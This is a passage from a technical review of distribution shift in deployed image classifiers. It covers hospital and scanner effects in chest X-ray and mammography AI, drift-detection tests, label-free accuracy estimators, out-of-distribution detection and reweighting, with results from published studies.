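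Researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

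At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8% in the emergency department), so even a classifier built for one hospital could predict pneumonia partly by identifying the scanner.

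Zech and colleagues tested whether networks exploit differences in pneumonia prevalence between hospitals. They built training sets with equal numbers of patients from NIH and Mount Sinai and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the network could use the hospital to help predict pneumonia. This shortcut raised the AUC to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but lowered it to 0.641 on images from Indiana.

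The test used stored images in a simulated screening task, so no patient received a wrong result. Both the patients and the labels differed between hospitals. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's images from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility. Some of the drop in performance between hospitals may therefore reflect concept shift, a change in what "pneumonia" meant.

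Accuracy can also differ considerably within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a network for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same place. The second set continued to January 2022, but time alone can't explain the lower AUC because both sets covered March 2020 to February 2021.

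### A software update on the X-ray machine

Breast-screening classifiers score how suspicious each mammogram looks and recommend recalling the woman for more tests if the score reaches a threshold. A small change in the images can shift many scores across that threshold.

Researchers ran a commercial classifier on the stored mammograms of 55,916 women screened by a Scottish service between 2016 and 2019. At the vendor's preset threshold, the classifier would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. After the vendor set a new threshold using local images, the classifier's monthly recall rates were between 8% and 13%. They rose to between 24% and 39% after the X-ray machines received a software update, although the classifier had not changed.

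A change in the patients is unlikely to explain the rise, because four machines got the update at different times and the recall rate on each jumped after its own update. The radiologists who read the same images recalled about as many women as before. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) appear to discuss this case in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*. They explain that the update changed the sharpness of the images in a way people could hardly see. They describe the rise as roughly fourfold, but it appears nearer threefold from the monthly rates.

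In this test on old images, using one threshold before the update and a higher one after it lowered the overall recall rate to 13.0%. The classifier would then have flagged 277 of the 303 screen-detected cancers, compared with 261 for the first human reader, but it would still have recalled more than twice as many women as that reader. In live use, if no one had been monitoring the recall rate, the update would have sent many healthy women for further tests or given the radiologists many more cases to settle.

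To find out how common such differences between machines are, Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 mammography systems in the United Kingdom from January 2023 to February 2024. Each of the seven models was in use with two to seven software versions, and some clinics had their own image-processing settings. In a separate record of 26 machines from one manufacturer between 2011 and 2024, two to six software versions were in use at any one time. The audit did not include classifiers, so it can't show how many of these differences affect them.

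Training images also lag behind the machines in use because a mammogram ideally counts as normal only after a clear follow-up screen, which in the United Kingdom comes three years later. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a collection of about 40,000 mammography examinations, more than half of which came from the Lorad Selenia, an older scanner that does not appear among the 498 systems in the audit.

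### One classifier on three scanners

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners in a Swiss screening programme. A commercial classifier scored 22,673 mammograms from 2022 and 2023 on a scale up to 100. The researchers looked for the threshold with the highest average of sensitivity and specificity, first for all scanners together and then for each separately.

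| Scanner | Median score | Sensitivity / specificity with a shared threshold of 23 (%) | Threshold of its own | Sensitivity / specificity with that threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 90.5 / 76.9 | 37 | 87.8 / 87.6 |
| GE | 8 | 90.5 / 77.6 | 30 | 90.5 / 83.1 |
| Philips | 3 | 65.7 / 95.4 | 16 | 77.1 / 92.0 |

With the shared threshold, the classifier missed 12 of the 35 cancers on the Philips scanner. It also raised far fewer false alarms there, which suggests that much of the problem was a threshold set too high for that scanner's low scores. With a lower threshold, it detected four of the 12 missed cancers. Blum and colleagues still judge its performance on Philips images to be poor, and suggest that a programme might have to stop using it on such a device.

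That conclusion is reasonable for cancer screening, where a missed cancer usually matters more than a false alarm, but 35 cancers are too few to tell how much worse the classifier really was. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% on Philips with its own threshold and 87.7% on Siemens, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same images they used to measure accuracy, which inflates all the results in the last column.

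A plausible cause is that the classifier was trained on few Philips images. An executive at the company that makes it told the researchers that most of the roughly six million training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The company has not published the details. The classifier was licensed for all three scanners, and neither the programme nor its radiologists had known that the classifier's scores differed so much between scanners. A radiologist used to Siemens images could have taken a score of 20 on a Philips image as reassuring, although it was above the best threshold for the Philips machine.

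### When the images changed and accuracy held

Google's mammography classifier underwent a similar shift in London but could still separate cancers from healthy breasts. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested it on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. It found more cancers than the first human reader, and the results were similar across three manufacturers. They then ran it on new patients at 12 sites in London between November 2023 and February 2024, with thresholds based on the older images. Radiologists did not see its output.

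After about two weeks, the classifier was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Yet the AUC was 0.98, which matched a comparable measurement on the old images. Both results could be explained if the new images raised most scores by a similar amount. This would leave the order of the scores, and therefore the AUC, much the same, but put many more women above a fixed threshold.

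Whether accuracy held depends on how it is measured. The classifier flagged about 12% of the women for recall, but screening found cancer in fewer than 1%, so at least 11% of the classifier's answers were false alarms. Raising the threshold reduced recalls to 6.7% at one service and 10.0% at the other, while the human first readers recalled 4.7% at both. The researchers had aimed for a rate no more than two percentage points above the human one, and only the first service met that target.

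New scanners probably explain part of the shift. In the older images, the classifier recalled 6.3% of women photographed with the Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those photographed with its successor, the Selenia Dimensions. The Dimensions produced only about 6% of the images from those two models, so it had little effect on the overall recall rate at the time. Kelly and colleagues also mention changes in the patients and in the habits of the human readers. The evidence that the classifier stayed accurate is limited, because the London trial included only 73 cancers and lasted a few months. The trial also can't show how many cancers the classifier and the radiologists both missed.

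A single figure for a long period can hide changes in performance. According to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a Scottish system for reading eye photographs had a sensitivity of 96.6% on images from 11 years. That average would be much the same if sensitivity had fallen by a few percentage points in the last two years.

### Photographs by blind users

Outside medicine, the closest match to the hypothetical upload app is a service that lets blind people photograph something and ask what it is. In *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (2023), Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari built a test set from 8,900 such photographs, which blind people had taken with their phones and sent to sighted helpers. Crowd workers marked which of 200 ImageNet classes appeared in each picture. The researchers then ran 100 ImageNet classifiers on the pictures and counted a prediction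 as correct if it matched any marked class.

Every classifier scored lower on the new photographs than on ImageNet, by 15.7 to 42.3 percentage points. VOLO, the most accurate on the new photographs, fell from 87.0% to 57.2%. The comparison is rough because ImageNet has more classes (1,000) and usually accepts only one label per picture, but both differences should have made the new test easier, so they are unlikely to explain the drop.

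People who can't see the frame often cut off part of the object or photograph it sideways. Workers recorded such flaws in 7,147 of the pictures.

| Photographs | Number | VOLO's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw noted | 3,949 | 59.7 |
| Blurred | 2,528 | 56.9 |
| Too dark | 287 | 55.4 |
| Badly framed | 3,755 | 54.7 |
| Too bright | 320 | 53.1 |
| Rotated | 1,112 | 49.6 |
| Partly covered | 169 | 40.8 |

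VOLO lost 27 points even on the photographs in the top row, so the flaws don't explain the whole loss. Unusual angles, cluttered rooms and a different mix of objects may account for much of those 27 points. Ten of the 200 classes appeared in 5,005 of the photographs, but these ten were easier than the rest, so the uneven mix raised the scores if anything.

The top row isn't a clean comparison, though, because a photograph could count as both flawless and flawed. It was labelled flawless if at least two of five workers saw no flaw, and blurred if at least two saw blur. The researchers list 5,193 flawed and 3,949 flawless photographs out of 7,147, so at least 1,995 must be in both groups. Because of this overlap, the flaws probably have a larger effect than the table suggests.

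Accuracy on artificially damaged images was a poor guide to accuracy on photographs with real flaws. Across 90 classifiers, each point of accuracy gained on ImageNet-C, which uses computed blur and noise, went with a gain of only 0.56 points on the real photographs. Techniques designed to make classifiers robust gave almost no effective robustness on the new test, while training on larger collections gave an average of 3.7 points. This agrees with the findings of Taori and colleagues on other natural datasets. The new test is better evidence about real use because the photographers had a practical reason for taking the pictures.

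The photographs came from real use, but the photographers got their answers from people rather than from the classifiers. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari kept a photograph only if at least two of five written descriptions named one of the chosen classes. Pictures that sighted people could not make out are therefore mostly missing, and the classifiers would probably have done worse for blind users than they did in this test. The classifiers all date from before 2023, and the strongest current models may do much better.

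### Why there are so few records

The correct answer often arrives too late to be useful. Kelly and colleagues waited 39 months to learn which women in their older images had developed cancer. The classifier's sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only the cancers that screening had found at the time, but 54.1% when they added those that appeared later, using the same classifier and images. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible on the earlier mammogram, so the lower figure isn't simply more accurate. But a service that compares this year's early figure with an older, complete one would see a sharp change in sensitivity even if the classifier's performance hadn't changed.

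In London the researchers had to use the recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy because it is available immediately. It can rise because the scanner has changed or because more women have cancer, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which. For many other classifiers, the developers never learn the correct answer. Someone who gets the wrong plant name from a phone app usually has no way of finding out, and has little reason to tell the developers.

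Measuring sensitivity takes longer when the class is rare. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring it to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers in each group of patients. At the London rate of about eight cancers per 1,000 women, that requires screening 19,000 to 25,000 women from each group. The scanner may well get another software update before that many women have been screened.

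Companies hold many of the relevant records and have little to gain from publishing a failure. Published tests are scarce even where regulators and buyers might expect them. A review by researchers at Osaka Metropolitan University found 545 studies of 252 commercial products for reading medical scans, according to the Dutch trade publication ICT&health. Of these products, 135 had only one study each, and a single study can't compare performance before and after a change unless it happens to cover both periods, as the Scottish study did. A buyer of one of these products usually won't know how it performs on a different scanner.

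Field results are also hard to interpret because staff decide when to use a classifier and whether to believe it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used a classifier and 5.7 when they did not, and they recalled slightly fewer women when they used it. They chose when to use it, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. The figures also reflect the combined performance of radiologists and software, so if the classifier became less accurate, alert radiologists might compensate and the detection rate would hardly change.

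Acting on a classifier's output can leave no record of its errors. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer and the classifier flags eight of those 10. If doctors examine only the women it flags, their records will contain only those eight cancers, and its sensitivity will appear to be 100%. If a new scanner then causes it to flag only five, the records will contain five cancers and its sensitivity will still appear to be 100%. The only visible change will be that cancer seems rarer, which looks like harmless label shift until the missed patients return with symptoms.

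Running a classifier silently, as in London, avoids this because the women get their usual examinations regardless of its output. Another way is to examine a random sample of the women it clears, but the sample would have to be large because there are only two to five missed cancers per 1,000.

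## Trials of methods that detect shift without labels

An operator without labels can still compare live images with old ones, and the classifier's recent predictions with its earlier ones. These comparisons can detect changes fairly reliably, but methods that are good at detecting a change in the images often can't show whether it has reduced accuracy.

### Testing whether the images have changed

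A two-sample test takes a set of old images and a set of live ones and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between them. Raw pixels are a poor basis for this, so developers usually pass each image through a network and compare the resulting lists of numbers, called features. A common measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a similarity between two feature lists a and b,

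k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ),

which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ is usually the median distance between images in the two sets together. Then

MMD² = (average similarity of two old images) + (average similarity of two live images) − 2 × (average similarity of an old image and a live one).

If both sets come from the same distribution, MMD² is close to zero. To test whether the measured value could be due to chance, the developers mix the two sets, split the mixture at random into two new groups and compute MMD² again, repeating this perhaps 999 times. If 9 of the 999 random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%. This is below the usual limit of 5%, so the test raises an alarm.

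Another approach is to train a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell old images from live ones. Developers train it on half of each set and test it on the other half. If there is no shift, nothing distinguishes the two sets, and the classifier gets about 50% right. An accuracy significantly different from 50% means that the two sets differ, and the images it most confidently labels "live" give some idea of what has changed.

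The deployed classifier's scores can also serve as the features. For each class, the developers compare the old and live distributions of its score with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. Running one test per class makes a false alarm more likely, so they divide the 5% limit by the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, an alarm requires at least one p-value below 0.005%.

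In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these approaches on MNIST's handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating and zooming the images, making deliberate small pixel changes, or removing images of one class.

| Method | Shifts detected with 10 live images (%) | With 100 (%) | With 1,000 (%) | With 10,000 (%) |
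|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own scores, class by class | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |
| Domain classifier | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |
| Raw pixels, one by one | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |

The test on the classifier's own scores did best overall, and it needs no extra network. Its detection rate varied widely, however. With 100 live images, it detected 82% of the large shifts but only 14% of the small ones. Of the shifts that affected only a tenth of the images, it detected 25% with 100 images and 66% with 10,000.

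Some of the alarms were for harmless changes. In COIL-100, a collection of objects photographed from all sides, the researchers used one half of the rotation as old images and the other half as live ones. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was equally accurate on both halves. The tests also raised an alarm on MNIST's standard split into training and test images, which researchers had assumed was random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, with no noticeable effect on accuracy.

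Rabanser and colleagues suggested checking whether a shift is harmful by labelling the images that the domain classifier most confidently classifies as live and measuring accuracy on those. This takes far fewer labels than a full evaluation, but it measures accuracy only on the most unusual images. Suppose 5% of uploads are drawings, and an app is right on 40% of drawings and 87.5% of all uploads. If the domain classifier picks out only drawings, the check will show 40% accuracy.

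### How many uploads it takes

Suppose that drawings rise from 2% to 5% of the upload app's pictures. If the app gets 90% of photographs and 40% of drawings right, its accuracy falls from 89% to 87.5%. If someone could reliably tell drawings from photographs, counting them would be enough. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the rise, the usual approximation for the number of live images is

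n = [1.96 √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 √(0.05 × 0.95)]² / (0.05 − 0.02)²,

or about 230. An exact calculation gives nearer 270, because the counts are small.

A domain classifier needs many more images, because it has to learn from them that drawings have become more common. The best it can do is label every drawing "live" and every photograph "old". On equal numbers of old and live images, this is right for 5% of the live ones and 98% of the old ones, or 51.5% overall. Distinguishing 51.5% from the 50% expected by chance, with the same error rates, takes about 5,700 live images and as many old ones, half of them for training. This assumes that the classifier learns to recognise drawings perfectly from the training half, which contains only about 200 of them.

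The number of images needed to detect a change depends on how visible the change is, not on how much it harms accuracy. If a phone maker's watermark spreads from 10% to 50% of uploads, ten live images are enough to notice it, even if it has no effect on accuracy. With a large sample, even tiny changes become statistically significant. Counting the drawings among 40,000 live images would probably reveal a rise from 2% to 2.2%, which lowers the app's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Such alarms correctly indicate that the mix has changed, but a busy app would get them constantly.

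Detectors can miss a shift when the sample is small. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) trained three networks on one collection of satellite images and tested them on two others, where all three lost accuracy. Two monitoring packages generally detected the change more often as the number of images per test grew. One detector, based on the Hellinger distance, rarely raised an alarm on small batches. Its behavior also varied with the network and the collection, so a batch size that works for one classifier may not suit another.

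### Changes that the classifier ignores

A network's features can change without affecting its outputs. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two public chest X-ray classifiers. The last layer of each computes its outputs z linearly from 1,024 features h, as z = Wh + b. A change δ in the features leaves the outputs the same if Wδ = 0, which holds in 1,013 independent directions for each network. The researchers moved the features of 2,000 images in one such direction, by three different amounts for each network. An MMD test on the features raised an alarm all six times, and a test on the outputs never did. Both tests were correct, but the feature test's alarms could not have meant a loss of accuracy, because the outputs had not changed.

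The researchers then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. Both had false-alarm rates of 3% to 7% on unaltered images. In a typical case, about 87% of the change in the features lay in directions that had no effect on the five outputs under study.

Badea and colleagues tested whether a larger alarm signal meant more harm by using each signal to predict the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The average change in the output probabilities predicted this rise with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average rise. The feature signals did no better than guessing the average. For losses in AUC, however, the MMD on features gave the best predictions, and the average change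 in probabilities did worse than guessing. An operator therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before choosing a signal.

The alterations were artificial, and both classifiers were weak, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71 on the study's hospital images. The classifiers' weakness doesn't explain the result, because two other networks with AUCs of about 0.77 also showed feature alarms without any change in output.

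### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some methods try to estimate live accuracy directly. Garg and colleagues proved that unlabelled images can't determine live accuracy without an assumption about the shift, but they also proposed a practical method called average thresholded confidence. The developers take a confidence score s for each labelled held-out image, such as the classifier's highest class score. They choose a threshold t so that the share of held-out images with s < t equals the share the classifier gets wrong. The estimated live error is then the share of live images with s < t.

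If the upload app gets 11% of held-out images wrong, the developers set the threshold t so that 11% of those images score below it. If 25% of live images score below the same t, they estimate live accuracy at 75%. This estimate is correct as long as the share of live images below t equals the share the classifier gets wrong, even if they are not the same images.

The method assumes that the share of images scoring below the threshold t still equals the classifier's error rate after the shift. This can fail if an app's developers chose t almost entirely from photographs and the classifier is often confidently wrong about drawings. Suppose both rates are 10% for photographs, but the classifier gets 60% of drawings wrong and only 30% of drawings score below t. If drawings make up 30% of the live images, the method estimates accuracy at about 84%, while the true figure is 75%.

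Garg and colleagues tested average thresholded confidence on synthetically corrupted images, new versions of ImageNet, new subtypes of known classes and datasets from real applications. Its accuracy estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, using one threshold per classifier for all the shifts. This is good evidence that confidence falls along with accuracy under many common shifts. In Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, however, estimators without guarantees mostly overestimated accuracy, which is more dangerous for a monitoring system than underestimating it.

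### Estimating accuracy from agreement

When two classifiers disagree about an image, at least one is wrong, so disagreement gives some information about error. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when accuracy on shifted images is a linear function of accuracy on ordinary images across many networks, the rate at which pairs of networks agree on shifted images is usually also a linear function of their agreement on ordinary images, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so developers can find the line from agreement and use it to predict accuracy on shifted images.

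As an invented example, suppose the app's developers train several networks. Pairs that agree on 80% of held-out images agree on 64% of live ones, pairs that agree on 90% agree on 78%, and the other pairs lie on the same line:

live agreement = 1.4 × held-out agreement − 48,

in percentage points. Putting the app's held-out accuracy of 89% into this formula gives an estimated live accuracy of 76.6%.

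The method did better than earlier ones across many networks and datasets, and developers can check whether it is likely to work by seeing whether the agreement rates fall on a line. The paper doesn't claim that the pattern always holds, and the match between the two lines seems to be specific to neural networks. Passing the check also doesn't guarantee a correct estimate. If all the networks have learned from the same photographs that anything curved and yellow is a banana, they may agree on the wrong answer for a yellow crescent moon.

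Neither confidence nor agreement can detect a pure concept shift, such as reclassifying plantains as "other fruit", because every network's answers stay the same.

### Alarms only for harmful shift

Recent methods are designed to raise an alarm only when a shift is harmful. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, use disagreement between models as the signal. They report low false-alarm rates under harmless shifts, both on standard benchmarks and on a large hospital medicine dataset. They also derive how many samples the method needs to detect harmful shifts reliably.

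*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful if the model's error in deployment rises too far above its error under normal conditions. Its method tests for this repeatedly as data arrive, with a guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate, and tries to raise correct alarms quickly. Prediction-powered methods combine many predicted labels with a few true ones, so they need fewer true labels but still need some.

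*When to Trust a PFN* (November 2026) gives error rates for an alarm that uses no live labels. The paper concerns large pretrained models for tables of data, but its tests include datasets derived from images. One statistic, λ, measures how far the live data differ from the old. Alone, it detected harmful shifts 80% of the time on average but also raised alarms on four harmless ones, including one in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The full method therefore adds a second test and raises an alarm only if both are positive, which can remove false alarms but not add any. It still detected harmful shifts 77% of the time. Most of the additional misses were on datasets where λ was already weak, including PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

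The paper also proves that no better statistic can fully solve the problem, because accuracy falls only if more inputs land where the model makes mistakes, and locating those mistakes requires labels.

Even a fairly good detector can raise mostly false alarms if harmful shifts are rare. Suppose a harmful shift occurs in one month out of 20, and a detector catches 77% of these but also raises an alarm in 10% of the other months. About 71% of its alarms will then be false. An operator who investigates each alarm by labelling a few hundred images may find this acceptable, but one who takes the classifier out of service each time probably won't.

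### Chest X-rays during the arrival of COVID-19

The best test of drift detection on a real stream of images comes from Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken there from January 2016 to December 2020. They ran a classifier for 14 findings, such as pneumonia, and looked for drift around March 2020, when COVID-19 brought many X-rays with previously uncommon hazy patches in both lungs and patients with other conditions stayed away.

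The drift test compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between them. For each image, the researchers combined features from an autoencoder (a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them) with the classifier's 14 outputs, then applied an MMD test. The test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each with a delay. Part of the delay probably arose because patient numbers fell and the researchers had to lengthen the periods to collect 500 images.

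The AUC, averaged over the 14 findings, stayed roughly level through the first wave even though the data shifted. The alarm was therefore false by the standard of the harmful-shift methods, although it correctly detected a change that was obvious to radiologists.

A stable average AUC is limited evidence that the classifier was still safe to use. COVID-19 wasn't one of the 14 findings, so failing to recognise it as a new disease did not count as an error. As in the London mammography trial, a general rise in the scores could also have produced many more positive results without lowering the AUC. When Kore and colleagues simulated a change in the share of patients from each hospital site, the average measures changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings changed more. A program had also extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports, and its accuracy might have changed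 during the pandemic.

In simulations, the drift test could miss large changes. The researchers replaced part of the live sample with X-rays of men. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when they replaced half of the sample. With 4,000 images, the test raised an alarm only once they had replaced 40%. Since a test on 500 images did detect COVID-19, the disease must have changed the images much more than these replacements did. Sensitivity also varied between groups. Replacing 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for an alarm, but it took 30% for patients over 65. One reason may be that the younger group made up only 6% of patients, so replacing 5% of the sample nearly doubled its share. This does not explain the result for inpatients and outpatients, where the larger group was easier to detect.

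Comparing each month with a recent one also makes slow drift hard to detect. If the images change a little every month for five years, each comparison covers only about two months of the change. Comparing with a fixed set of old images avoids this, but eventually every test will raise an alarm. Repeated testing also adds false alarms, because the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. With 12 independent tests a year at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

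Kore and colleagues see drift detection mainly as a signal to collect labels and measure accuracy again. It can also show that a labelled sample is out of date. If the upload app's operator measures accuracy every month on a labelled sample that is 2% drawings, the result will stay at 89% even after drawings have risen to 30% of uploads and true accuracy has fallen to 75%. A drift test on the uploads could reveal the mismatch.

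### New styles and new classes

The tests so far compare groups of images, but an app may also need to decide whether to answer for a single picture. It should decline to name a jackfruit, which isn't one of its classes. But *Unified Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) points out that rejecting every unusual image would also discard correct answers about familiar classes in a new style, such as drawn bananas.

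Detectors for single images often fail to distinguish new classes from new styles. Yang and colleagues studied this with ImageNet-OOD, their set of 31,807 photographs of classes absent from ImageNet's usual 1,000. They chose images that look much like ImageNet's, so that a detector would have to respond to the new class rather than to a new style. They tested nine detectors with 13 networks. The simplest detector flags an image when the classifier's highest class score is low. The others use more complicated calculations on the outputs or features. The table gives AUCs in per cent, where 50 is chance.

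| Detector | New classes against ordinary ImageNet photographs | New classes against sketches of known classes | Wrong answers against right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class score | 79.8 | 46.4 | 86.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 80.7 | 38.0 | 84.8 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| KNN | 59.3 | 26.3 | 55.0 |

Every detector did worse than chance in the middle column, which means it usually scored a sketch of a known class, such as a banana, as more foreign than a photograph of something the classifier had never learned. On photographs alone, the best of the newer detectors improved on simply using the classifier's highest class score by less than one point. The highest class score was also the best method for finding the classifier's mistakes, which the last column measures on ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD together.

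A small change to a familiar image can mislead a detector. In one example, researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier still recognised the bird with 98% confidence. The detector, ViM, had ranked the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the images of new classes, but it ranked the zoomed version as more familiar than only 62% of them.

Researchers disagree about whether newer detectors recognise a new style well when that is the goal. In *Covariate Shift Detection via Domain Interpolation Sensitivity*, Gokhale, Feinglass and Yang trained classifiers on one style, such as photographs, and tested whether detectors could pick out other styles. Three detectors designed to find new classes did worse than using the classifier's highest class score. Gokhale and colleagues got better results by blending each test image slightly with training images and measuring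 how the score for the predicted class changed. Yang and colleagues had found newer detectors more sensitive to style, but they used larger networks trained on ImageNet, so the results may depend on the network and the data.

Vision-language models such as CLIP may recognise changes of style more easily. In *Detecting Covariate Shifts with Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Heng and Soh (2025) assembled ImageNet-CS from six shifted datasets derived from ImageNet. CLIP detected the shifts better than conventional supervised methods, without any training for the task. A likely reason is that its training data contained many drawings captioned as drawings. However, detecting that an image is a sketch does not establish that its classification is wrong, since the large CLIP model classifies 60% of ImageNet Sketch correctly.

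CLIP-based detectors detect new classes poorly when the image style also changes. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, tested nine of them. The best had an AUC of 81% when known and new classes both came from ordinary ImageNet photographs, and 75% when the test also included renditions and damaged images. On satellite images, including some from years after the training images, all nine scored between 51% and 56%, close to chance. Fine-tuning on a few labelled camera-trap pictures made CLIP much better at naming known animals, but the best detectors of unknown animals did not use this training.

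### What NIST lists as unsolved

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. Rao, Keller and colleagues concentrate on generative AI, such as chatbots, but note that the concepts also apply to other machine learning. The survey collects practitioners' views and does not test any monitoring method.

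The survey lists detecting drift and performance loss as an obstacle practitioners still face, along with the shortage of reliable labels to check a system against. It also identifies a need for performance baselines and thresholds for the size of deviation that should trigger a review. A p-value can't serve as such a threshold because, as in the app's example, it can be tiny for a harmless watermark and unremarkable for a harmful rise in drawings.

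How often to monitor is also an open question, and participants asked whether a fixed schedule or particular events should prompt a new evaluation. For image classifiers, a scanner update would be an obvious event, but the operator has to know about it. Rao and colleagues also report uncertainty about who should do the monitoring, who is responsible for fixing a problem, and how an organisation should respond to an anomaly.

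## Trials of reweighting, adaptation and retraining

An operator who confirms that accuracy has fallen can choose among several repairs. Some need only the unlabelled images that users already send, while others need labels for a sample of those images. Full retraining usually needs many labels and a new test before release.

### Reweighting the old training images

The upload app's developers could retrain on their old labelled images, counting each drawing 15 times to match its importance weight. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether such weights change what a large network learns. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs and weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as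 dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training images, the number of images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 models trained with different weightings gave the same answer, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same weighting but different random starting parameters. The comparison favours the first group because each of its answers was a majority vote of nine training runs. Still, the choice of weighting seems to have affected the answers about as little as chance differences between runs.

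The weights fade because the network can get every training image right, so it never has to give up one image to get another. Its loss doesn't quite reach zero, though. For a linear classifier, the loss on an image well inside the correct side of the boundary is roughly exp(−s × m), where m is the image's distance from the boundary and s is the overall size of the parameters. Multiplying this loss by a weight w gives

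w × exp(−s × m) = exp(−s × [m − ln(w)/s]).

The weight therefore has the same effect as moving the image closer to the boundary by ln(w)/s. For a drawing with a weight of 15, that distance is 2.7 when s is 1 and 0.027 when s is 100. Training keeps increasing s, because larger parameters lower the loss on images the model already classifies correctly, so the effect of the weight shrinks towards zero. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally describes the same process for deep networks.

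L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, limits s and restores part of the effect. The effect of a weight of 15 then depends on the strength of the penalty, which developers normally choose for other reasons. Byrd and Lipton found that batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal numbers, also restored some of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that stopping training early preserves some of the effect, but deciding when to stop raises the same difficulty.

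Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, so their experiments concern label shift. There is less evidence on covariate shift. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small student project, found little difference in accuracy with and without weights, but its test data may have been unsuitable. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* reports that combining learned features with weights computed from them gave the highest average accuracy of four variants across six synthetic and real datasets.

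For label shift, developers can correct the network's scores without retraining it. They multiply each class's score by the ratio of its share of live images to its share of training images, then rescale the scores to add up to 1. For the blurred crescent that could be a banana or a squash, this raises the score for banana from one half to five sixths. The method works only if the original scores were accurate probabilities and the developers know the live shares.

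### Recomputing normalisation statistics

Another repair changes a few stored numbers inside the network. A batch normalisation layer takes each feature z, subtracts its mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

z′ = (z − μ) / σ.

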